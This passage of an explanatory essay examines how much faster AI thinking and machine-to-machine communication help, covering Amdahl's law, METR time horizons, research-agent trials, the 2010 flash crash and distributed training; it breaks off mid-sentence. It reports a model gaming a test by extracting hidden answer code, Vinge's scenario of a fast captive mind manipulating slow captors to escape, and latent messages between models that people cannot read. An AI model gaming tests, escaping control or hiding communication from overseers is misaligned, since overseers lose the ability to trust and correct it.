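Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors, applies equally well to a project that is part thinking and part waiting. If thinking takes up a fraction *t* of the project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *t*) + *t*/*s*)

A two-year project might consist of one year of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments or other people. An AI that thinks 75 times faster finishes the thinking in about five days, but the waiting still takes a year. The whole project is therefore only about 1.97 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than twice as fast.

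The table gives the speedup of a whole project for different amounts of thinking.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 75 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 43 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 70 | 909 |

Very fast thinking is fully useful only in work with almost no waiting. If just 1% of a project is waiting, an AI that thinks 75 times faster loses more than 40% of its speed advantage.

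The formula assumes that the amount of waiting stays the same, but a fast thinker might be able to reduce it by studying existing results more thoroughly, running simulations and choosing its experiments more carefully. Suppose the AI in the two-year project does ten times as much thinking as a person would have done, and this lets it skip half of the experiments. The thinking then takes about seven weeks and the waiting six months, so the project is 3.2 times faster instead of 1.97. The "half" is an assumption, and in many fields existing data may not contain enough to replace an experiment. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts something similar in AI research, where a smarter researcher would get more out of each training run but would still have to wait for it to finish.

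Anthropic offers a rough real-world comparison. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. By Anthropic's own index of test results, however, its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI use.

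If AI made part of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's formula would give an overall speedup of 1.9 times when that part was about 52% of the total. This calculation isn't a measurement. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and doubling research work doesn't necessarily make models improve twice as fast. METR also found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The public can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

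### Which work has few waits

The minimum time for a task also depends on how many times the thinker must wait for an answer from the outside world. If it needs *k* answers in sequence and each takes time *w*, the task takes at least *k* × *w*. A programmer who needs 200 successive test runs of 30 seconds each will wait at least 100 minutes, and a biologist who needs 20 successive experiments of two weeks each will wait at least 40 weeks. Thinking faster doesn't shorten either wait, though thinking better may reduce the number of tests or experiments.

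Mathematics involves little waiting because a mathematician can do most of the work without outside feedback, and software can check a formal proof quickly. Programming is similar when the tests are short. But the tests for a large program can take hours, and training a large AI model takes weeks or longer.

Breaking into a computer network also involves mostly short waits. The target machines reply within a fraction of a second, and an attacker can practise on its own copy of the software they run. Some attacks still have to wait for an employee to open an email, and attackers may go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders also have to wait if a person must approve disconnecting a server, and a fast attacker can keep working until that person has read the alert and decided.

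In biology, cells take time to grow, and testing whether a drug prevents relapse within a year takes at least a year. In manufacturing, machines and materials limit the speed of work. Second Thoughts gives the example of a crane operator, who needs considerable skill but can't work faster than the crane. The speed of politics depends on when votes are scheduled and how quickly people can listen, discuss and change their minds. A fast AI would still have to wait for a politician to finish a sentence, though it could use that time to prepare for every likely reply.

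Most fields contain both kinds of work. For example, a computer can design a protein in minutes, but a laboratory may need weeks to make and test it. An AI that sped up only the designing would soon produce far more designs than the laboratory could test. Choosing the best designs to test would help somewhat, but the laboratory would still run the same number of tests.

Today's AI agents, language models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, save time partly by taking fewer steps than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things. Some of their advantage therefore comes from what they know and would remain even if they produced tokens no faster than a person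 thinks.

### More reasoning before a deadline

Board games make it unusually easy to measure how much extra thinking helps. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks used the AlphaZero method. Before each move, the network suggests promising moves and the program searches through the positions that might follow.

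Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512 and found that more searching could make up for less training. A network with a tenth of the training played equally well if it searched about 15 times as many positions. By this rule, a program fast enough to search 75 times as many positions in the same time would play like one with about 39 times as much training. But as each network searched more, its strength followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off.

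Jones had expected computing power to help much more in training than in search, and suggested that the difference was small because search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. If the same is true elsewhere, a fast AI of ordinary ability could sometimes match a slower one trained far more heavily.

In the same experiments, a Hex player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. The result would be the same if each player drew random numbers, the better-trained player drew twice as many, and the highest number won. The match could be a coincidence, but Jones suggests that each player may simply have a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute. If so, more compute gives a player more chances to find a good strategy without giving it a deeper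 understanding of the game.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago. But all of these games have exact rules, so a program can simulate thousands of possible futures and always tell who has won, whereas a company planning to enter a new market has no such simulator.

Open-ended engineering gave a less favourable result in 2024. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with human experts in *RE-Bench*, a set of seven problems in machine-learning engineering. One of the problems was to make a program run faster on a GPU. The human results came from 71 attempts of eight hours each by 61 experts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high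 as the agents. (The 32 hours were spread over several separate attempts, so nobody worked on a problem continuously for that long.)

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. If the agents and their experiments had run 16 times faster, they would have reached their 32-hour score in two hours. They would have been even further ahead of people who had two hours, but still well behind people who had 32. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are very old models, so the result is weak evidence of how current agents would compare.

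*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a more recent test of how extra computation affects a single model. GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition mathematics problems at once, without writing out any reasoning (a chain of thought, or "CoT"). It got about 77% of them right. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problems, but the model had to process each of them and could apparently use some of that computation to work on the answer.

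Counting to 1,000 gave no further improvement. The effect was much smaller on a test of graduate-level science, and counting generally made the model do worse on a test of strategic reasoning with numbers. Written reasoning should help more than counting, because each step can build on the one before. Extra computation of either kind helps only when the model can use it productively.

### What time horizons measure

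METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a problem an AI can handle. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the probability that an agent completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has an even chance of succeeding. If *b* is 1, its chance rises to 80% on tasks a quarter as long.

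In a post about the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace, not, as the name suggests, how long the agent can work without help. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may complete a task that takes a human ten hours in one hour. To count as long, a task also has to be hard to divide. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but a long search for a fault in a complex program can count as a single long task because each discovery affects what to try next.

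Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since the start of 2024. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

This growth came from new models and better training, so it doesn't measure what extra thinking time does for a given model. The tests suggest that the agents seldom lack time. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so a failure on a long task is more likely to mean that the agent made a mistake than that it ran out of tokens. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it faster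 probably wouldn't have helped with the tasks it always failed.

The longest horizons are also the least reliable. METR's January set had 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, but it had measured how long people took on only five of them and estimated the rest. The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, and METR says that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

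The way cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

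Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

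A reliable trend on test problems may still exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real research, which is messier, than on tests. It adds that OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. METR also notes that its own tasks, unlike most professional work, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

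### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the classic objection to relying on speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He called a mind that only thinks faster than a person "weakly" superhuman, and expected a strongly superhuman mind to be profoundly different.

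The usual reply is that the AI under discussion starts with a human-level mind. Unlike dogs, people can use extra time to read what others have discovered, keep notes, and follow written instructions for methods they would never have invented. A person with a thousand years could learn every branch of mathematics, though perhaps not advance all of them. Vinge's example shows that speed can't replace a missing ability, but not that speed is of little use to a mind that already has it.

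Vinge thought that fast thinking could be dangerous. He described a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given several years of subjective time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" for the captors that would also happen to set the prisoner free.

The reply to Vinge is weaker if an AI matches humans in some respects but falls below them in others. Research, for example, requires judging when an idea is worth pursuing and when to give it up. An AI that reasoned well at each step but lacked this judgement might spend a thousand years refining a bad idea.

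### Time that agents could not use

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found signs of this problem in current agents. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the central research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

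The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and one objected that the agent had drawn a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failed attempts.

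The agents didn't fail for lack of time. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and found no new one in the more than 100 hours remaining. Both spent less than half their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would not have produced a positive result.

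They also think the agents didn't understand how much they could do in an hour. An agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it learned from text written by people, who can't. If this explanation is right, a fast AI might waste much of its speed until developers train it to plan around what it can actually do.

More reasoning helped somewhat. In trial runs on the same questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning at each decision might improve the results further, but that more days or money wouldn't change them much. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a system that told the model to continue whenever it stopped early. The model used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

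Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The original authors had also spent months on their papers, so the AI and the humans did not have equal time. Some of the researchers are publicly sceptical that AI research will soon escape human control, which they acknowledge could have influenced their interpretation. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

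METR's latest results suggest that the problem isn't limited to these two experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which may explain why judgement has improved more slowly than programming.

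Current agents therefore fall short of the human-level reasoner that the weaker claim assumes, at least in their judgement about research. Their failures suggest that making today's agents faster would help much more with well-defined problems than with choosing which problems to work on, but they don't show what a fast AI with good judgement could do.

### Markets faster than people

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can think. Sotala noted that extra speed would be most valuable in time-critical decisions, and financial markets have many of these. High-frequency trading firms use specialised programs that react to price changes within thousandths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

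The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this competition in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They looked at two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices drift apart, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the average profit from each hardly changed. Firms had to keep getting faster because the first to react took the profit. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

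General reasoning is too slow for this work. A language model that produced 750 tokens per second would write about five tokens in 7 milliseconds. The successful programs follow simple rules and react almost immediately, so their advantage does not come from general intelligence.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed how such programs can outpace the people responsible for them. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, it began when an investment company set out to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The company's program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

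High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to one another. These trades raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. In one 14-second period, the traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

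An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

Each program followed its instructions, and the harm came from the programs interacting so fast that people had little time to work out what was happening. High-frequency trading did not start the crash, since the large sale came first and the market was already nervous. The five-second pause worked because people had designed it in advance and every trade in the contracts had to go through one exchange. Defenders of a computer network under attack often have no single point where they can stop everything, and they can't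 take back stolen data the way the exchanges cancelled trades.

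## How much information machines can pass to one another

The trading programs in the flash crash got information about one another only through prices. Copies of a language model can exchange far more, including their internal states and what they have learned in training. A single link between AI servers carries about ten billion times as many bits per second as speech. The practical advantage is much smaller, because a model takes time to write a message and much of the other data it could send is redundant.

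### How fast people communicate

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech carries about 39 bits per second on average across 17 languages. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that a syllable carries between 5 bits (a choice among 32 possibilities) and 8 bits (256 possibilities), depending on the language. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable produce fewer syllables per second, so the information rates are nearly the same.

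That figure describes the sounds of speech. A listener who follows the meaning can predict many of them, so the words carry less information. Bergey and DeDeo estimate about 13 bits per second at the level of words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The fingers don't seem to limit the rate. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorised its arrangement, which is worth 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds of looking, or 12 bits per second. Their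 other examples range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the limit does not seem to apply to the unconscious control of movement. They argued that movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes (reported in Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025).

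The objection matters little here, since people exchange ideas by conscious speech, reading and writing. People may also think faster than they can express themselves. Jiang (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026) points out that the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so nobody knows how fast any hidden stream of thought might be. A brain implant that could read such a stream would still have to wait for its user to decide which thoughts to express.

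People also lose some of the information they exchange because they misunderstand one another. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that everyone else meant the same thing by the word.

### The links between machines

According to Nvidia's specifications, each of its Blackwell chips can send 900 gigabytes (7.2 trillion bits) per second to other chips in the same group. Connections between servers are slower, typically 400 or 800 billion bits per second for each chip. Over long distances, one colour of light in an optical fibre can carry about 800 billion bits per second, and a fibre carries many colours at once. Google's Dunant cable can carry 250 trillion bits per second across the Atlantic.

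The table shows how long it would take to send different kinds of data from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The times are based on 17 bits per token and 16 bits for all other numbers, and exclude latency.

| What the model sends | Size | Over a 400-gigabit link | At the rate of speech, 39 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message of 1,000 tokens | 2 kilobytes | 0.04 microseconds | 7 minutes |
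| The activations for one token at one layer | 16 kilobytes | 0.3 microseconds | 56 minutes |
| The cached states for 1,000 tokens | 328 megabytes | 7 milliseconds | 2 years |
| All the weights | 140 gigabytes | 2.8 seconds | 900 years |

Latency matters more as the distance grows. Light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, however much data it carries. This model needs 320 exchanges between chips for each token, so if half of its chips were 1,000 kilometres from the other half, each token would take at least 1.6 seconds. A fast copy of the model therefore has to run in one place, but separate copies can be far apart if they communicate less often.

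### Text messages

The simplest way for two models to communicate is for one to write text and the other to read it. This works between any two models that know the same language, and people can read the messages too.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(100,000), or about 17 bits, but at one bit per character, a typical token of English text carries only about 4. A model writing 2,200 tokens per second, the highest speed that Amazon claims for Ergo, would send roughly 9,000 bits per second. That is nearly 700 times as much as a person conveys in spoken words, but a tiny fraction of what the link can carry.

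When language models communicate in text, writing takes much longer than reading. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models working together on exam questions. The first took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, but the second took only 32 milliseconds to read a 332-token prompt that included it. Reading was about 170 times as fast per token, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to write them one at a time.

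Sending the same words in a faster code would achieve little. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice assistants identified each other as AIs and switched from English to modem-like sounds. The sounds still carried text, using a program called ggwave that sends 8 to 16 characters per second. A person speaking 160 words a minute conveys about 13 characters per second.

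A model can share existing text without the delay of writing it. One copy can send ten thousand others a library of documents almost at once, and they can all read it at the same time. A person reading at 238 words a minute, the average for non-fiction that Xie and Alanwar give, would need more than 50 hours to read a million tokens. A model reading at the speed of the small model in the experiment would need less than two minutes, though reading slows down as texts get longer.

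Machines can pass on material that would overwhelm a human reader. A scientific paper leaves out most failed experiments and technical details because its readers have limited time. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which AI agents received a package containing the full history of a project and its raw evidence. The agents' accuracy on questions about the work rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, but their success rate in reproducing the results rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%.

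Copies of a model also need fewer words to communicate than strangers do. Jiang notes that a short sentence between people can convey a lot because they share a language, a history and a situation. Two copies share everything in their weights, so a brief reference to a method can be enough for one to know what the other means.

### Activations and cached states

A model can also send its activations directly. A vector (a list of numbers) of 10,000 activations at 16 bits each takes 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as many as a token. The idea is that a token records only the word the model chose, while the activations also reflect the alternatives it considered and facts it associated with the text.

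Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, tested a simple way for one language model to pass its activations to another. The sending model processes its prompt up to the 26th layer and stops. The receiving model does the same with its own prompt, and the program replaces the activations for the last token of that prompt with the sender's. The receiver continues from there and writes its answer. Neither model needs further training.

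In one test, the sender saw a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver had to name the country Alice was in. In another, the sender saw notes about three companies, and the receiver had to choose one to invest in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

| Communication | Naming the country | Choosing the company |
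|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 54 |
| A text message | 77 | 86 |
| Activations | 83 | 96 |
| None needed, one model sees both prompts | 86 | 100 |

Sending activations recovered most of what the receiver lost by not seeing the other prompt. Adding or averaging the two sets of activations was less reliable, perhaps because the result did not resemble anything the receiver normally processes.

Ramesh and Li then had two Llama models of different sizes answer exam questions, and compared the method with a debate in which each model wrote an answer and revised it after reading the other's. The largest improvement over debate was 27%, in formal logic, where the score rose from 37 to 47 out of 100. But debate scored higher on school mathematics, by 75 to 64. The activations transfer only what the sender has worked out before writing anything, which would explain the lower score if the mathematics problems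 require several written steps.

Ramesh and Li calculate that their method needs less than a quarter of the computation that communicating in text does. Their formula assumes that a model reprocesses its whole prompt for every token it writes. Real systems store the earlier results and reuse them, so the saving in practice would probably be smaller.

Those stored results are a model's key-value cache, the activations it keeps for every earlier token. Fu and colleagues' method, Cache-to-Cache, sends the whole cache instead of one vector. Both models first read the same question. A small network, the "fuser", then translates the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds it to the receiver's own. The fuser also learns which layers to leave unchanged, since changing some makes the answers worse. Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on half a million examples, and did not alter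 either model.

The receiver's average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models, and about 3% to 5% higher than when the models communicated in text. It also answered 2.5 times as fast on average. In the timed example, the total time fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.45 because the sender no longer had to write anything. The questions were mostly multiple-choice and needed very short answers, so the results don't show whether the method helps with long projects.

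Sotala thought that better communication between digital minds would depend on how easy the minds were to understand and modify. The fuser learned to translate between two models without anyone having to work out what their activations meant, but a disadvantage is that people can't read the messages.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further with a method called LatentMAS. Each agent reasons by feeding its final activations back in as its next input, without writing tokens. It then passes its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes an answer. On nine sets of test questions, they report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models or teams communicating in text, with 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast. The method needed no training, but the agents all ran the same model, so each could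 use the previous one's cache directly.

### Why size overstates information

A large message doesn't necessarily give the receiver much information. In Ramesh and Li's country test, the sender's vector contained 4,096 numbers and took up about 65,000 bits. There are about 195 countries, so the receiver needed fewer than 8 bits to pick the right one. Choosing among the three companies took about 1.6 bits. The vector probably contained other information, but neither test required it.

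Many of the numbers in a cache also depend on one another. Fu and colleagues measured this with "effective rank", roughly the number of independent ways in which the stored numbers vary. After fusion, it rose from 388 to 395 for one half of the receiver's cache and from 532 to 560 for the other. The fuser therefore added only a little variety, even though it drew on the sender's entire cache. Individual numbers are also more precise than they need to be, and engineers can often store them in 8 bits or fewer with little effect on the answers.

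A model computes its activations from its input and its weights, so if two copies have the same weights, either can reconstruct the other's activations by reading the same text. The cache then contains no information that the text lacks, however much larger it is. Ramesh and Li therefore had to use two different models in their exam tests, because identical models reading the same question would have had identical activations and no information to exchange.

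For copies of one model, sharing a cache therefore saves computation without adding knowledge. Mistral Large 2's cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Reading the text again at 10,000 tokens per second would take 10 seconds. If the models have different weights, the cache can also contain information that the receiver could not have derived from the text, because the sender's weights may encode facts that the receiver's do not.

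Jiang makes a similar distinction for brain implants between the signals an implant can record, the part a computer can decode, and the part a person means to communicate. Adding electrodes increases the signals recorded, but the other two may grow much more slowly.

### Sending all the weights

Sending a model's weights to another machine creates a complete copy of the model, and takes seconds within a data centre. Over a home connection at a billion bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would arrive in a little over two hours.

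The file is again larger than the information in it. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained small models on random data, which a model can reproduce only by memorising it. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight, though each weight took up 16 or 32 bits. If the same is true of larger models, the 140-gigabyte Llama model could hold at most about 32 gigabytes of memorised information.

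A machine that receives a complete set of weights has to replace its own. Suppose one copy has trained on French law and another on German law. If the first loads the second's weights, it gains German law but loses what it learned about French law. To learn together, copies need a way to combine the changes to their weights. Moving a single finished skill between copies without this loss is a separate problem.

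### Pooling what copies learn

Developers already do this when they train large models. They put the same weights on many groups of chips and give each group different examples. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change every weight slightly to reduce the errors on its own examples. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*)/*n*

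Here *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>n</sub>* are the gradients from the *n* groups, and *η* sets the size of the change. After each step the groups still have identical weights, and each has learned from examples that only the other groups processed.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds have a decisive advantage over people because identical models can directly exchange updates for a trillion weights. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. People have to teach through sentences, which Hinton estimates carry perhaps a hundred bits each, and the listener has to work out how to change their own brain to match. Hinton compares the way models share updates to having 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

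The argument is right about how large models acquire broad knowledge. Thousands of chips can process different parts of the internet, and the resulting model learns from all of it, which no group of people could do by talking. But the comparison of a hundred bits with a trillion numbers has the same weakness as the comparison of tokens with activations. If a copy reads one new sentence, its gradient may contain a trillion numbers, but the other copies could calculate them all from the sentence and their existing weights. Sending the sentence would therefore give them the same information.

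Averaging gradients also spreads rare facts less well than Hinton's comparison suggests. If only one copy in 10,000 comes across a fact, its gradient makes up one ten-thousandth of the average, and the change may be too small for any copy to learn the fact. Making every change 10,000 times larger would also magnify the other copies' errors. Models reliably learn facts that appear many times in their training data. If only one copy discovers something important, it could usually share it faster by writing a note for the others to read.

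Pooled updates are more useful for lessons that are hard to put into words. Thousands of copies might each practise a slightly different programming task and find that certain habits tend to work. A single attempt would provide little evidence, but averaging the updates from all the attempts could improve every copy.

### Training across distant clusters

Ordinary pooling requires very fast links because the groups exchange gradients after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each, a gradient is 20 gigabytes. If a step takes five seconds, each group must send 32 billion bits per second. That rate is manageable inside a data centre but expensive between distant data centres.

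Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind reduced this traffic with a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every cluster of chips starts with the same weights.
2. Each cluster trains on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each cluster subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the total change it has made.
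4. The clusters exchange these changes and average them.
5. An outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a single large gradient and updates the starting weights. It also uses momentum, which means that it carries over part of the previous updates and so keeps moving in directions that earlier rounds agreed on.
6. Every cluster loads the updated weights, and the process starts again.

The clusters communicate once every 500 steps, so average traffic in the example falls from 32 billion bits per second to 64 million, which an ordinary home fibre connection can carry. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, eight clusters using DiLoCo produced a model as good as one trained with constant communication. These models had at most 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

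*Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), from many of the same researchers, made the method more practical. The clusters exchange one part of the model at a time while they continue training, so they don't all need a fast link at the same moment. Each number in an update is also compressed to 4 bits. For models with billions of weights, the method matched the quality of ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

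Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied how DiLoCo performs as models grow. They fitted formulas to results from models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights and checked the predictions on models with up to 10 billion. Splitting training among more clusters made the results somewhat worse, but this effect shrank as the models grew. With a single cluster, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training, because the outer optimiser helps even when there are no other clusters to communicate with.

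The company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Thirty independent contributors supplied the computers, and up to 14 servers on three continents worked at the same time. The chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing, depending on how far apart they were. Copies can therefore pool what they learn even when they are far apart, though INTELLECT-1 is only about a hundredth of the size of Amazon's Ergo.

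DiLoCo also shows that copies can learn separately for a few hundred steps, then combine their results and continue from identical weights. But the copies in these experiments all had the same task and similar data. The weights of copies that spent months in different jobs would diverge much more.

Averaging the weights of a network's copies can fail badly when the copies have learned incompatible solutions. Suppose a network computes *y* = *abx* from an input *x*, where *a* and *b* are weights, and the correct answer is *y* = *x*. One copy learns *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and another learns *a* = −1 and *b* = −1. Both are always correct, but averaging their weights gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, so the combined network always outputs zero. Copies that start from the same weights and average them often are unlikely to learn incompatible solutions.

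### A million copies learning for a day

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated that by the end of the decade, copies of a single model could pool what they learn and gain the equivalent of 2,500 years of human learning in one day. That is roughly the experience a million copies would accumulate by working at human speed for a day, since a million days is about 2,700 years.

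The amount of data would be manageable. If each copy produced 10 tokens per second, a million copies would produce 864 billion tokens a day. At that rate, they would take about 17 days to produce as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3, which was about 15 trillion. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing it, so training on all of them would be expensive, but the developer could train on only the most useful ones.

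However, a million days of parallel work are a poor substitute for 2,700 consecutive years. A medical student uses what they learned in the first year to understand the second. A million copies that start on the same morning begin with the same knowledge, and if they share updates only at the end of the day, none benefits from the others' discoveries until then. They could pool their updates every few minutes instead, but the benefit of adding more copies to each update eventually levels off.

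McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple rule for this. If each update averages *B* examples, the number of updates needed to reach a given level of skill is roughly

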